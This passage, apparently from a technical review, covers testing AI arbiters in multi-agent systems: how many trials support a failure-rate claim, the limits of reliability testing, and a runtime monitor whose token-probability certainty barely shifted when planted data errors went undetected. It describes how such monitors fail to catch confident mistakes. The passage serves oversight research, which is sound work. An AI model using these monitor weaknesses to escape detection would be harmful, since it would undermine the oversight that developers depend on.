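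The merged system should also beat the best single model, since a developer who decided against merging would deploy that model rather than an average one. In the chemical-lookup study, Tunctürk and colleagues calculated how many demands each option could handle before a failure became more likely than not. At the pessimistic end of their estimates, the vote reached that point after 11 demands and the best model after 19. They suggest repeating the assessment whenever a model, a prompt or the mix of demands changes, and releasing the new version only if it passes. They also propose logging the voter's failures so that a later study can estimate its failure rate instead of assuming it.

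### How many tests are enough

Suppose an arbiter fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough trials that an arbiter with exactly that failure rate would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

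The tester therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The number is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a claim of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials and a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one trial fails, a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials in total.

An arbiter must fail much less often than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 would complete all 2,995 trials without a failure only 37% of the time.

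The trials must also resemble real demands and be independent of each other. Repeats of one question are not independent, as in the chemical-lookup study, so asking 30 questions 100 times each does not count as 3,000 independent trials.

Planting disagreements can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a simple program passes on unanimous answers, so the judge decides only the 5% of demands on which the models disagree. To keep the judge's failures below 1 in 1,000 demands, its failure rate on disagreements must be below 1 in 50. Showing that takes 149 disagreements without a failure. A random sample of 2,995 demands would contain about the same number of disagreements, and the other 2,800 or so demands would not test the judge. But the planted disagreements must be typical of those in real use, and the 1-in-1,000 claim no longer holds if the models start to disagree more often.

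Aviation's reliability targets are far too strict to verify with this kind of testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for the first failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

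Butler and Finelli also rule out two apparent shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to test each redundant part and multiply the failure rates. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But a century of testing would probably not reveal a shared weakness that makes two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testing replicated arbiters separately therefore cannot show that the group is reliable enough.

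The difficulty is smaller for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A judge model usually takes longer than that, and someone has to know the right answer to each of about 400 million test cases. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". For an AI arbiter, testing can realistically support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and perhaps 1 in 10,000. A stronger claim needs a proof, or a design in which the arbiter's mistakes do little harm.

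### Monitoring an arbiter in use

Test results apply only while the models and the demands stay similar. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey on validating AI agents, recommends recording events between agents, such as lost messages, conflicting instructions and slow hand-offs. If these become more common, the developer should test the system again, even if each agent still looks normal. For an arbiter, the equivalent figures are the rates of disagreements, overrides and missing channels, and how often each channel's answer wins.

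Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, built a monitor for a system that estimates insurance risks. A central hub assigns work to four agents, which prepare the data, build a model, review the work and explain the result. The monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the probability that the language model gave each token it wrote, and averages these over the agent's output.
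2. A calibration step, based on earlier runs, converts the average into an estimated probability that the agent did its task correctly.
3. A Bayesian network, which represents how each task depends on earlier ones, combines the estimates into one figure for the whole workflow.

In one example, certainty was about 80% for most steps but only 55% for the whole workflow. A person who looked at each agent separately could easily miss how quickly the uncertainty accumulates.

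The researchers then planted errors in the data in 20 different ways, such as missing values and shifted populations. The table compares three small language models running the same system.

| Language model | Planted errors that the system detected | Average certainty, original data | Average certainty, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 55% | 56% |
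| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 60% | 58% |

The monitor's score barely changed when the data were wrong, and the model that missed the most errors was also the most certain. A language model can write fluently about bad data, and the probability of its words mainly reflects that fluency. Custers and Aslansefat present the monitor "not as a proof of output correctness". It can show where doubt accumulates, but a developer would need other checks to catch confident mistakes.

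The monitor also depends on the component it would need to watch. The hub that assigns the work also collects the agents' figures and updates the network, so a fault in the hub could affect both the assignments and the monitoring. A separate program that reads the agents' original records would avoid this.

### What standards require

Aviation regulators set a numerical target, and engineers have to show that the whole system, including its voters, meets it. AI developers have had much less guidance. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report supported by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote that the governance of such systems had "no established standards or mature practices".

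More general standards can still supply a method. Reid and colleagues use ISO 31000, a standard for managing any kind of risk. It separates identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and serious it is, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Tunctürk and colleagues took their method for common-cause failures from IEC 61508.

Neither source gives a failure rate that an AI arbiter must meet. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what is acceptable, because that depends on what the system is for. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and exposing the system to real consequences only gradually. An organisation that follows this advice should set the acceptable failure rate before testing, since that rate determines how many trials it needs.
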